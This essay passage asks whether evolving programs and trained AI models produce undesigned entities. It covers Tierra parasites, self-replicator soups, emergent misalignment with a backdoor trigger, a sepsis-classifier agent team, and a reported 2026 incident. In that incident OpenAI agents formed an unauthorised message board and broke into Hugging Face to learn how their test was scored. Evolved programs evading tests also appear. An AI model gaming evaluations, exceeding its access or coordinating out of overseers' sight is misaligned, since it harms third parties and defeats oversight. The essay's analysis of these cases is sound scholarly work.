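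Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which he had originally written to help debug the simulator. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how it works. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its size, and requests a block of memory that big. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and releases the copy as a separate program with its own simulated processor. Three features of the system then produce evolution:

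- **Errors.** The system flips roughly one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, and flips other bits throughout the soup at a lower rate.
- **Memory.** When the soup is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs. Older ones and those that generate many errors usually go first.
- **Time.** The programs take turns to run, so one that needs fewer turns to copy itself can leave more descendants.

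Parasites depended on two further features of Tierra. A program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run code anywhere. Programs also mark places in their code with labels, which are short patterns of 1s and 0s, and a jump instruction sends the processor to the nearest label that fits. The ancestor marks its end with 1110 and its copying routine with 1100.

A single flipped bit can change the label on a program's copying routine from 1100 to 1110, the label that marks the program's end. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces a daughter of that length, without the copying routine. When the daughter tries to use the missing routine, the system searches the surrounding memory for its label, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If an ancestor is within range, the daughter's processor runs the ancestor's routine to copy the daughter. The short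 program cannot reproduce alone, but it can persist indefinitely in a soup with ancestors. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

Programs of 79 instructions then evolved, and some of them resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant programs, it reproduced for a while and then died out. Later, a direct descendant of that parasite overcame the immunity. It was 51 instructions long, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Ray tested fourteen other parasites of the same length, and none could invade.

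There were also hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites. One had 80 instructions, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 of them. When a parasite's processor ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine sent the processor to code that measured the hyper-parasite and stored its location and size, instead of returning it to the parasite's code. From then on, the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

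Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a population of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could reproduce only when similar programs lay next to them in memory, because each relied on its neighbour to pass the processor back. Later, cheats of 27 instructions settled between these neighbours and captured the processor as it passed. This sequence took about a billion executed instructions. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray had expected to tinker for perhaps years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

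Nobody designed the 45-instruction parasite. Ray made it possible by letting programs run one another's code, and he points out that the simulated computer's design determines how programs can interact. But he did not write the parasite, and he could not have listed in advance everything his rules allowed.

Ray wanted his system to produce things he had not thought of, so a defender of the extension view could argue that the parasite fulfilled his intention. But the parasite can fulfil this unusual intention only if Ray did not design the parasite, so anyone who makes this argument has accepted that it is undesigned.

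It is harder to say whether any of these programs has ends of its own. On the historical account of function, the hyper-parasite's extra measuring code is for taking over other programs' processors, because that effect is why the code spread. Nobody gave it that function, so it meets, in a small way, the demand for a purpose that nobody put in the machine. But hearts also have functions of this kind, and they have no goals. The hyper-parasite does not compare ways of capturing a processor or try another when one fails, so it seems wrong to say it has ends.

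In a similar system called Avida, Charles Ofria tried to prevent programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study something else. Whenever a program mutated, he paused the run, timed the mutant in a separate test, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they were not deleted. Ofria switched to random inputs, but programs then evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so many still passed. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the main population.

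Programs that copy themselves quickly multiply unless something removes them, and Ofria's test removed only those that copied quickly during the test. The programs could therefore do what Lehman and colleagues describe as "playing dead" without wishing to deceive anyone. Ofria's mistake explains how copying speeds could rise, but the rise did not serve his purpose or anyone else's.

### Copying programs from random bytes

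Ray had to write his ancestor by hand. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether self-replicators could arise without one. Most of their experiments used BFF, a language in which ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and the rest do nothing when run. A BFF program's instructions and data occupy the same string of bytes, so it can overwrite itself as it runs. The procedure is simple:

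1. Fill a soup with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes.
2. Choose programs at random in pairs and join each pair end to end, making a string of 128 bytes.
3. Run the string until it stops or reaches a fixed limit.
4. Cut the string in half and return both halves to the soup, with whatever changes they have undergone.
5. Alter a few bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024%, and start the next round.

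Nobody scores the programs, and their number never changes. A self-replicator in this soup is a program that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself. One that arose was a short loop that copied one instruction on each pass. It wrote the copy backwards, but the copy was still identical because the program was a palindrome.

Self-replicators took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers mainly by compressing the soup, since random bytes hardly compress while a soup full of copies compresses very well. To test whether the self-replicators had been there from the start by luck, they stopped runs after 128 rounds. Only three soups in 1,000 had been taken over, compared with 22% when they added one handwritten self-replicator at the start. Takeovers were slightly more common than in the original runs, at about 50%, when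 they turned off random changes and fixed the sequence of pairings. They concluded that self-replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

In July 2026 a group that included two of the same researchers corrected this conclusion. The original experiments could detect a self-replicator only after it had spread. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that tests individual programs. It pairs a program with random bytes, runs the pair, pairs the resulting copy with new random bytes, and continues for five generations. After repeating this several times, it checks how many of the program's 64 bytes consistently survive. The detector let them compare interacting programs with a much simpler method, generating random programs one after another and testing each.

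| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, as common as in bytes that interacting programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set a program's reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. Knierim and colleagues describe this last method as roughly 25 times more efficient than interaction. That figure seems to be based on the number of interactions. There were 2.5 million interactions, and each produced two programs to test. The ratio is about 53 when calculated per program tested.

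Random sampling replaces all 64 bytes each time, while an interaction usually changes only a few, so the comparison may be unfair. The researchers therefore also tried changing existing programs gradually. With one byte in 200 changing at each step and new bytes drawn in the most favourable proportions, they needed about 1.9 million programs, still fewer than interaction needed.

However, the result depends on how the sampling is tuned. If all byte values are equally likely, random sampling is about six times slower than interaction. Interaction makes useful bytes more common without anyone's help, but random sampling can be faster if someone who knows which bytes are instructions makes those bytes more likely.

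Self-replicators still need to interact with other programs to spread. If programs are generated and tested separately, one that can copy itself has no others to overwrite. In another experiment, the researchers cancelled any interaction that combined code in more than a set number of stages. Self-replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over.

The correction weakens the claim that interaction has a special power to create self-replicators. It does not make them any more designed, since a program drawn at random has no more of an author than one that forms in a soup. It does affect what counts as an undesigned entity, because such an entity has to last. A self-replicator generated in isolation is an unusual string of bytes, and it becomes a lasting part of a system only when it can copy itself over other programs.

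### Copying and calculating together

Another study from July 2026 combined a goal set by the researchers with self-copying that nobody had programmed. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine language of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 separate grids and gave each grid a polynomial (a formula built from powers of a number *x*) to calculate. In each round, a program that gave the right answer for three values of *x* had up to a 100% chance of being run together with another program, less a deduction for the number of steps it had taken. Programs that failed had a 30% chance.

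Correct answers only gave a program more opportunities to interact. To spread, it also had to contain instructions that copied it over its partner. Over a million rounds, programs that could both answer correctly and copy themselves consistently evolved.

The first self-replicators to spread used a long chain of instructions, each pair of which copied two bytes. The chain filled all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation, so the number of polynomials solved fell as these programs multiplied. Later, programs that used a single Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory took over. They needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved polynomials recovered and grew. The polynomial tasks sped up this change, but it also happened without them, because the compact programs were less vulnerable to random errors. When the researchers removed the block-copying instruction and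 all but one of its close relatives, programs evolved that copied themselves with a loop built around the remaining one.

In a minority of runs, programs also came to behave differently during tests. The system passed *x* to each program in one register, a small store inside the processor. That register always held zero during interactions, but in tests it held some other number fifteen times out of sixteen. Some programs stopped early if the number was not zero, which reduced the deduction for long calculations, and copied themselves if it was zero. The researchers had intended the register only to deliver *x*.

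The extension view accounts for the calculations fairly well, because people chose the polynomials and rewarded correct answers. It accounts less well for the copying. After the 2024 experiments, Cicala and colleagues had good reason to expect self-replicators, but nobody specified how they should copy themselves, and the first kind to spread made the population worse at the task people had set.

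The researchers also compared this system with one that copied programs automatically. The automatic version solved more of the difficult polynomials because its programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation. Designing the copying would therefore work better if the only goal were to get answers.

### Choosing the conditions

A defender of the extension view can point out that every self-replicator in these experiments arose from conditions that somebody deliberately arranged. Researchers chose the instructions, the amount of memory, the time limits and the error rates, and in Tierra they also wrote the ancestor.

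The choice of conditions matters. Ray designed Tierra's language to be evolvable, because a random change to an ordinary machine-language program almost always breaks it. He kept the language to 32 instructions and modelled its labels on the way molecules fit together. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. A self-replicator they wrote by hand often took over when they put it in a soup, but none arose from random bytes, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and a variant of the language that allowed one of 25 bytes produced none either. With another language, Forth, they found no single instruction set that produced self-replicators both in a soup of separate programs and on one long shared string.

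Researchers also tend to keep the set-ups that work, so the successes make self-replicators look easier to produce than they are. This is less of a concern with the Z80, because its makers designed it for ordinary computing. Even so, its engineers deliberately gave it an instruction for copying blocks of memory.

None of this means that anyone designed the resulting programs. A baker who leaves flour and water in a warm kitchen to make a sourdough starter chooses the flour, the jar and the temperature and hopes that yeast will grow, but does not design the yeast. There are 256⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible BFF programs of 64 bytes. If one in 29 million is a self-replicator, as random sampling suggests, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶ self-replicators. Whoever chose the language made all of these possible but did not select the one that took over a particular soup.

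The defender has a better argument based on information. A soup of this kind takes no outside input once it is running, and a deterministic procedure generates its random numbers from a starting number. Samuel's claim that only what someone put in can come out is therefore as true of the soup as of any other closed program. However, the starting number is arbitrary, and whoever picks it does not know which self-replicators it will produce, if any. The argument shows that the run adds no information, but not that anyone intended the result.

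### Whether new things keep appearing

A stronger beyond-design view would be that such systems can keep producing new kinds of things indefinitely. Researchers call this open-ended evolution, and Ray made it part of his definition of life. In *Reflecting on Open-Ended Evolution*, Stepney and Hoverd write that it is proving hard to achieve in software. They distinguish new things, new kinds of things, and new kinds of kinds, such as the first multicellular organisms. An evolving program whose candidates all share a fixed format can produce new things only within that format.

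Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, make similar distinctions by asking how much an observer has to change to describe what has happened:

- **Variation** fits the observer's existing model, as when a finch's beak gets longer.
- **Innovation** requires a change to the model, such as an additional species.
- **Emergence** requires a change to the concepts from which the observer builds models, such as adding the idea of a colony to a model that contained only individuals.

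They call a system open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence. Like Cariani's test, this classification depends on the observer's initial model. If that model contained only self-sufficient programs, Tierra's first parasite would be an innovation. The 61-instruction programs that reproduce only in groups come closer to emergence, but each still copies itself, not the group, so it is doubtful that the group counts as a new higher-level entity.

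In longer runs of Tierra that favoured neither small nor large programs, Ray found that program lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped abruptly to between about 400 and 800. He had not seen them settle in any other range. In a separate run of fifteen billion instructions, he found a program whose copying loop saved steps by doing three rounds of work on each pass, a technique that human programmers also use. Useful novelties could therefore appear late in a run, although this one improved copying, which the programs already did.

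Program length is only a rough measure of novelty, because a run that stops producing new lengths may still produce new behaviour. A few artificial systems have passed statistical tests for open-ended evolution, but Banzhaf and colleagues doubt the tests because, they say, even these systems fall far short of the diversity and complexity found in nature. The evidence suggests that novelty in artificial systems tends to level off, but it is less exact than a measured decline would be.

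Limited resources are one likely cause. Tierra's soup has room for 750 programs of 80 instructions. If each new level of organisation combines ten things from the level below, those programs could form 75 groups, and those could form only seven groups of groups, which would leave evolution little to select from. Cicala and colleagues likewise say that the 32-byte length of their programs limited the complexity of the solutions.

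As a remedy, Stepney and Hoverd propose a simulation that can alter its own basic categories while it runs. A program that simulates flocking, for example, normally contains objects for birds but not for flocks. Their system would recognise flocks as they formed and add them as objects that could affect the birds. Somebody would still have to write the code that recognises new patterns, and it might miss patterns that its author could not imagine.

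If novelty always levels off, the designers' choices limit what their systems can become. This counts against the more ambitious form of the beyond-design view, but a single parasite is still enough to show that some programs in these systems are undesigned. Nature may have limits too. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that endless novelty may be impossible in a finite universe, and that life is known to be open-ended only up to now.

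## Trained AI models and groups of AI agents

People always train an AI model towards a written goal, so trained models are more like the block creatures that Karl Sims bred for speed than like the parasites in Tierra. They can also meet the goal in ways nobody wanted, as those creatures did by falling over. But Sims judged his creatures only on the task he had bred them for, while a language model, which produces text, answers millions of requests unlike any its makers scored. Its makers have to hope that training on some requests has prepared it for the rest.

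### What the makers of a model specify

The makers of a language model choose its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns a text into a prediction. They choose the data, mostly enormous quantities of existing writing. They also choose an objective, a formula that measures how well the model is doing. In the first stage of training, the objective is to predict the next word. For a text of *n* words, the formula is

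loss = −(1/*n*) × [ln *p*(*x*₁) + ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + ln *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability that the model, with its present weights, gave to the word that came next. After the minus sign is applied, a word with a probability of 0.2 adds about 1.61 to the sum in the brackets and a word with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.69, so better predictions lower the loss. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more text.

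A model at this stage can continue almost any text, including a racist rant. Its makers therefore add more training stages in which people, automatic tests or other models grade its answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make well-graded answers more likely. Written guidance matters because somebody has to decide what earns a good grade.

No one writes down what a trained model will tell a particular person. The same is true of the parcel router's individual routes, but its designer wrote the rule that produces them. With a trained model, the training program finds the rule, and the examples do not fully determine which rule it finds. Suppose a delivery firm trains a model on ten thousand complaints about late parcels, each with a polite reply. A model that is polite to everybody and one that is polite only about late parcels would score the same on these examples. The firm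 wants the first, but training may produce the second without anyone having chosen between them.

### OpenAI's attempt to write the intention down

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to exercise judgement in situations that "their instructions don't explicitly address".

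A routing agent that followed this guidance would stay out of the timber merchant's yard even though nobody had mentioned yards, because it would work out that the dispatcher would object. OpenAI is in effect asking for only those subsidiary intentions that the people concerned would accept. Samuel's definition was broader and covered any aim that follows from those people's own aims.

OpenAI ranks the parties who direct its models because they may disagree. According to Newsroom America, the company sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. An updated "chain of command" explains which instruction applies when two conflict. OpenAI is trying to build a system with no goals of its own. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal,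 not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

For OpenAI, the extension view is an ambition, since the company would not need to train models to carry out its intentions if they did so automatically. A compiler translates every line of a program's source code into machine code, but nothing translates a Model Spec paragraph about care into a model's weights. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods. When an ordinary program departs from its specification, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code, but there may be no such line when a model departs from the Model Spec.

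In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old, which he thought was a solid document. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The delivery firm had the same problem. If several principles all lead to the same reply, the reply doesn't show which of them, if any, the model has learned.

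### Training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues show how far a model's behaviour can stray from the subject of its training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, which means they continued its training on a small, specialised dataset. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it.

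The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, some of which recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers, who had discovered the effect by accident, also tested a wider set of questions chosen beforehand, and the rate there was about 6%.

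They ruled out several explanations with other training sets:

- When the assistant's code was secure, the model gave almost no harmful answers, so training on code was not the cause.
- When the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it, for a class on computer security, the model again gave almost none. The assistant's side of these examples was identical to the original set.
- A model that had learned to comply with harmful requests behaved differently. It complied far more often than the insecure-code model did, but it was much less likely to volunteer hostile answers to innocent questions.
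- When the training examples contained insecure code only if a certain phrase appeared in the request, the harmful answers appeared with the phrase and hardly ever without it.

The last result is a concern for pre-release testing, because a tester who didn't know the phrase would find nothing wrong. *Nature* published an expanded version of the study in January 2026, in which the rate for GPT-4.1, a later model, was about half.

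The best current explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict all kinds of writing, including what liars and villains say. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning of this kind. A pattern of activity that in ordinary text was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters was, after fine-tuning, also active on unrelated questions. Strengthening this pattern in a normal model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in a fine-tuned model reduced them. Training a fine-tuned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

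This doesn't explain why training changes more than the code the model writes. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied this question using bad medical advice instead of bad code. They could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its other answers. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more generally, which gave a lower loss on the examples for the same amount of change to the weights. This also fits the security-class result, since a helpful model would write insecure code for a class that needed it, but wouldn't insert a vulnerability into someone's code without being asked.

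The explanation is good, but researchers found it afterwards. It would not have told Betley's group to expect 20% and not 2%.

A defender of the extension view can say that the 6,000 examples expressed a malicious intention and the model extended it. Something like this seems to be true, and the security-class result supports it, since only the user's purpose changed there. But the researchers were studying models, not trying to sabotage anyone's software, so the model behaved as though it were carrying out an intention that nobody had.

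The harmful answers were therefore unforeseen and unintended, but they are poor evidence that the model had goals of its own. It gave acceptable answers to the selected questions about four times in five, and a model with a settled goal of enslaving humanity would presumably either give harmful answers more consistently or hide its goal.

### Conventions that nobody chose

The behaviour of one copy of a model may not reveal what many copies will do together. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents built on language models play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list without knowing the other's choice. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. An agent saw only the rules and its own last few rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to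 a larger group.

At first, the agents chose many different names. Within about fifteen rounds per agent, the groups had nearly always settled on a single name. Most groups had 24 agents, and some had up to 200. The researchers had rewarded matching, so the agreement is unsurprising, but they had not picked the name. It was undesigned in the same way as the forty vans' habit of going clockwise around the market square.

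The study's more interesting finding concerns which name won. With some pairs of names, an agent with no history chose either one equally often, so one would expect half the groups to end up with each. In fact one name won far more often. The bias entered once agents had a history to respond to, and invented numbers show how little it takes. Suppose agents choose A or B equally often in the first round and repeat whatever succeeded. After a failure, those who chose A repeat it 60% of the time, while those who chose B repeat it 50% of the time and otherwise switch. In the second round,

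share choosing A = 25% + (25% × 0.6) + (25% × 0.5) = 52.5%

where the first 25% are the agents who matched on A. Agents choosing A now match slightly more often than agents choosing B, and the lead grows.

Anyone who tested a single fresh agent for bias would have found none. They could have discovered the collective bias by also testing how an agent responds to failure, so it isn't mysterious, but they would have needed to know that this was worth testing.

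Ashery and colleagues could also overturn a convention by adding agents that always used a different name. The share of such agents needed ranged from a few per cent of the group to about two-thirds, depending on the model. In an open system, an outsider could add these agents, and the new convention would then be the outsider's design rather than that of the people who built the group.

### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

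In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents work in which mistakes would hurt people. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less.

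No program could meet both the business goal and the goal of catching 95% of sepsis cases. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating *k* patients costs an average of $500 + $35*k*, so the business goal allows at most 14 treatments, and even a perfect program would miss half the cases. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss, and by how much.

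Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which one copy managed the project and the other eight each wrote part of the program. They tested five Anthropic models, of which Mythos Preview was the most capable. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Users therefore can't learn much about how a team of copies will behave by testing the model alone, and they may not learn much about how a team will behave on one task by testing it on another.

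The researchers explain this by diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people in a crowd each leaving an emergency to the others. A second model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely than lone agents to test the program, to notice the harm, and to try a fix once they had noticed. On average across the models, lone agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

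The statistics don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, since teams that tested their work may have differed in other ways. The evidence was also weaker on the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. But the results of the remedies are consistent with the explanation. Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, often did. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification seems to have worked differently, making the coders more cautious without making them test more.

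Each coder in the original team had done roughly what it was told. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because agents that exceed their instructions can be dangerous too. In this respect the team resembles the three delivery firms whose vans jammed a village street, except that here one designer set up the whole group. An extension theorist could fairly call the result bad management, which a better organisation chart largely fixed. But the researchers had to run the teams to learn which chart was better, and several sensible charts failed. They also tested only one company's models.

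### A theorem and a break-in

Two much larger groups of OpenAI's agents became famous in 2026. One proved a theorem that its designers wanted proved but did not know how to prove, and the other attacked a company without its designers' permission.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributes the work to 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

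OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes that direction in some detail. The staff chose the problem and wrote the prompts. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that ask for a proof that flows stay smooth and others the versions that ask for a disproof, so they had not decided which answer they wanted. Other agents, working on an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, surprised the staff by solving it in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems, showed them the new solution, and later shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the start.

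The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent one another 2.7 million messages. A person reading one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than 300 days to read them all. Wiener warned about this difference in speed between machines and people, but here it did no harm. A further 17 hours of machine work translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to follow the search to know that the result was right.

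No one has shown that any person already had the proof. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge had used on a related one. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI also says the result they had at the time was about the equations without viscosity. If some of their ideas reached the agents, Buckmaster and Alpöge deserve some of the credit, but the theorem would still have been new.

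The proof is like the router's unexpected route, but on a larger scale. It went beyond what its designers knew, and perhaps beyond what they could have worked out, but it was still within what they wanted. It is therefore consistent with the extension view, unless defenders of that view also want to credit OpenAI's staff with an idea that none of them had.

The other group began work on 8 July, when OpenAI started a test of how well its models could exploit known software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents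 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had mistakenly given impossible tasks to many of the agents that began the break-in at Hugging Face. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI describes the actions as "unintended" and as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

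Some people thought there was little to explain. Scientific American quoted one person as saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The computer scientist Cal Newport largely agreed, arguing in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that systems in this kind of test are supposed to break into computers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness in letting them reach any that mattered.

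Newport is right about the skill and seems right about the sloppiness, but he wrote before the METR investigation. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and agents that cheat on the test spoil the measurement. Learning how the scorer works is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's broad sense, since it follows from the goal of a passing score. But OpenAI would not have accepted it, just as the bottle factory's owner would not have accepted more bottles.

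Two findings make this case harder for the extension view to explain than the bottle factory. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and over 90% of those active on the board during the attack soon joined in. The router's program, by contrast, had no representation of trespassing when it sent a van across the timber yard. The agents evidently understood their designers' intention, at least in the sense that they could state it, so a better statement of it might not have stopped them. This is a difficulty for any plan to secure good behaviour mainly by helping models understand what people want, and it may be why OpenAI's announcement in October also mentioned oversight.

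Wijk and colleagues also found that agents helped one another to their own detriment. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results might be useful to the rest. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and the group developed rules about who could veto or halt an activity. The researchers attribute the cooperation partly to the agents' belief that the research would be broadly useful and partly to their general inclination to help "peers".

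An agent's goal of passing its own test doesn't explain this inclination to help. The inclination may be a distorted copy of something OpenAI wanted, since companies train models to be helpful. If so, somebody could trace it back to a designer, though nobody has yet. It is the closest either episode comes to showing a system with its own ends, but it is far from proof. The evidence comes largely from text the agents produced while reasoning, which may not accurately reflect what caused their actions, and the investigators had little time.

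The message board is much easier to classify as an undesigned entity. Nobody at OpenAI designed it, its rules or its division of labour, and it kept working as individual agents came and went. Activity fell sharply once many runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators. The board lasted for days, whereas one might expect a real institution to last for months.

### The extension view's current defenders

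Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist in Berlin, argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025) that an AI system is a tool carrying out a purpose that somebody else set. He says that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility, and that AI systems have none of these. In his account, they behave deterministically unless developers deliberately build in randomness, and when they misbehave, their makers adjust them, as one does with tools. He holds that until somebody builds an AI with general intelligence, whatever an AI system produces is "primarily the result of design decisions", a category in which he includes chance and mistakes.

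Whether the insecure-code experiment refutes this claim depends on what "result" means. Betley and colleagues decided what to train on, and their decision caused the hostile answers. But they chose the security-class examples just as deliberately, with the same code, and nobody knew beforehand that only the original examples would produce hostility. If "result" covers the effects of errors and random factors as well as decisions, the claim is true of anything a machine could do, so it cannot show that anyone designed the machine to do what it did. Determinism doesn't show this either, since a fixed outcome can be one that nobody intended.

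Rehak also holds that language models, like parrots, only recombine the texts they learned from. The Navier–Stokes proof makes it hard to maintain that this limits what they can achieve, although every proof recombines known steps in some sense.

His political point is stronger. He says that talk of independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and deploy them. After the July break-in, OpenAI began strengthening its incident response, as one would expect of a company answerable for a faulty product. It makes sense to hold the company responsible whether or not anyone there designed the message board.

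Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, make a more careful version of Rehak's claim. They say that designers decide how far a system behaves like something with intentions, by choosing how much it remembers, how far ahead it plans and which tools it can use without asking. They don't claim that designers decide what the system does, and they accept that harm may come from a chain of actions that no single person specified or anticipated. They therefore conclude that developers should measure a system's capacity for intention-like behaviour and keep it as low as the job allows.

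One proposal is to score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then average the five scores. It has no results so far, and the average could mislead. A system that scores 3 on everything averages 3, but so does one that scores 4, 0, 4, 4 and 3, which acts on its own initiative and persists without anticipating any of the consequences. The proposal does recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards.

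The biologist Johannes Jaeger goes further than either, and argues that no program can ever have goals of its own. The argument of Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A living thing continually makes and repairs its own parts, and it exists only as long as it does so.
2. It therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive, and it can act on its own behalf.
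3. A program does not make itself. People supply its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on.
4. A program's goals therefore always come from outside, and it acts on behalf of somebody or does not act at all.

This account is more informative than saying that machines are only machines, because it identifies what a machine would need. It also avoids Samuel's choice between magic and illusion. Jaeger thinks that bacteria have goals and that saying so is not unscientific. Jaeger also thinks that if anyone ever creates a general artificial intelligence, it will come out of a biology laboratory.

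The agents that sacrificed their own tasks in July fit Jaeger's account in that they showed little sign of a drive to keep themselves going. They fit the fourth step badly, because it is hard to name anybody on whose behalf they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not want the attack, and the agents had no other employer. Jaeger can answer that they were still pursuing a passing score, a goal that people had imposed. He would then keep his claim about where their goals came from, but give up the suggestion that a system with imposed goals must be acting for the person who imposed them.

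The step from the third premise to the conclusion is also weaker than it looks. Self-manufacture may be how organisms came to have goals, but it doesn't follow that it is the only way, and Dretske thought learning might be another. Jaeger also defines agency so that only something like an organism can have it, so evidence about what AI systems do can hardly count against his view. That evidence can count against his practical advice to treat programs simply as automated tools. Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with hundreds of attackers that divided up work and recruited one another, and whether the attackers were alive made no difference to that task.

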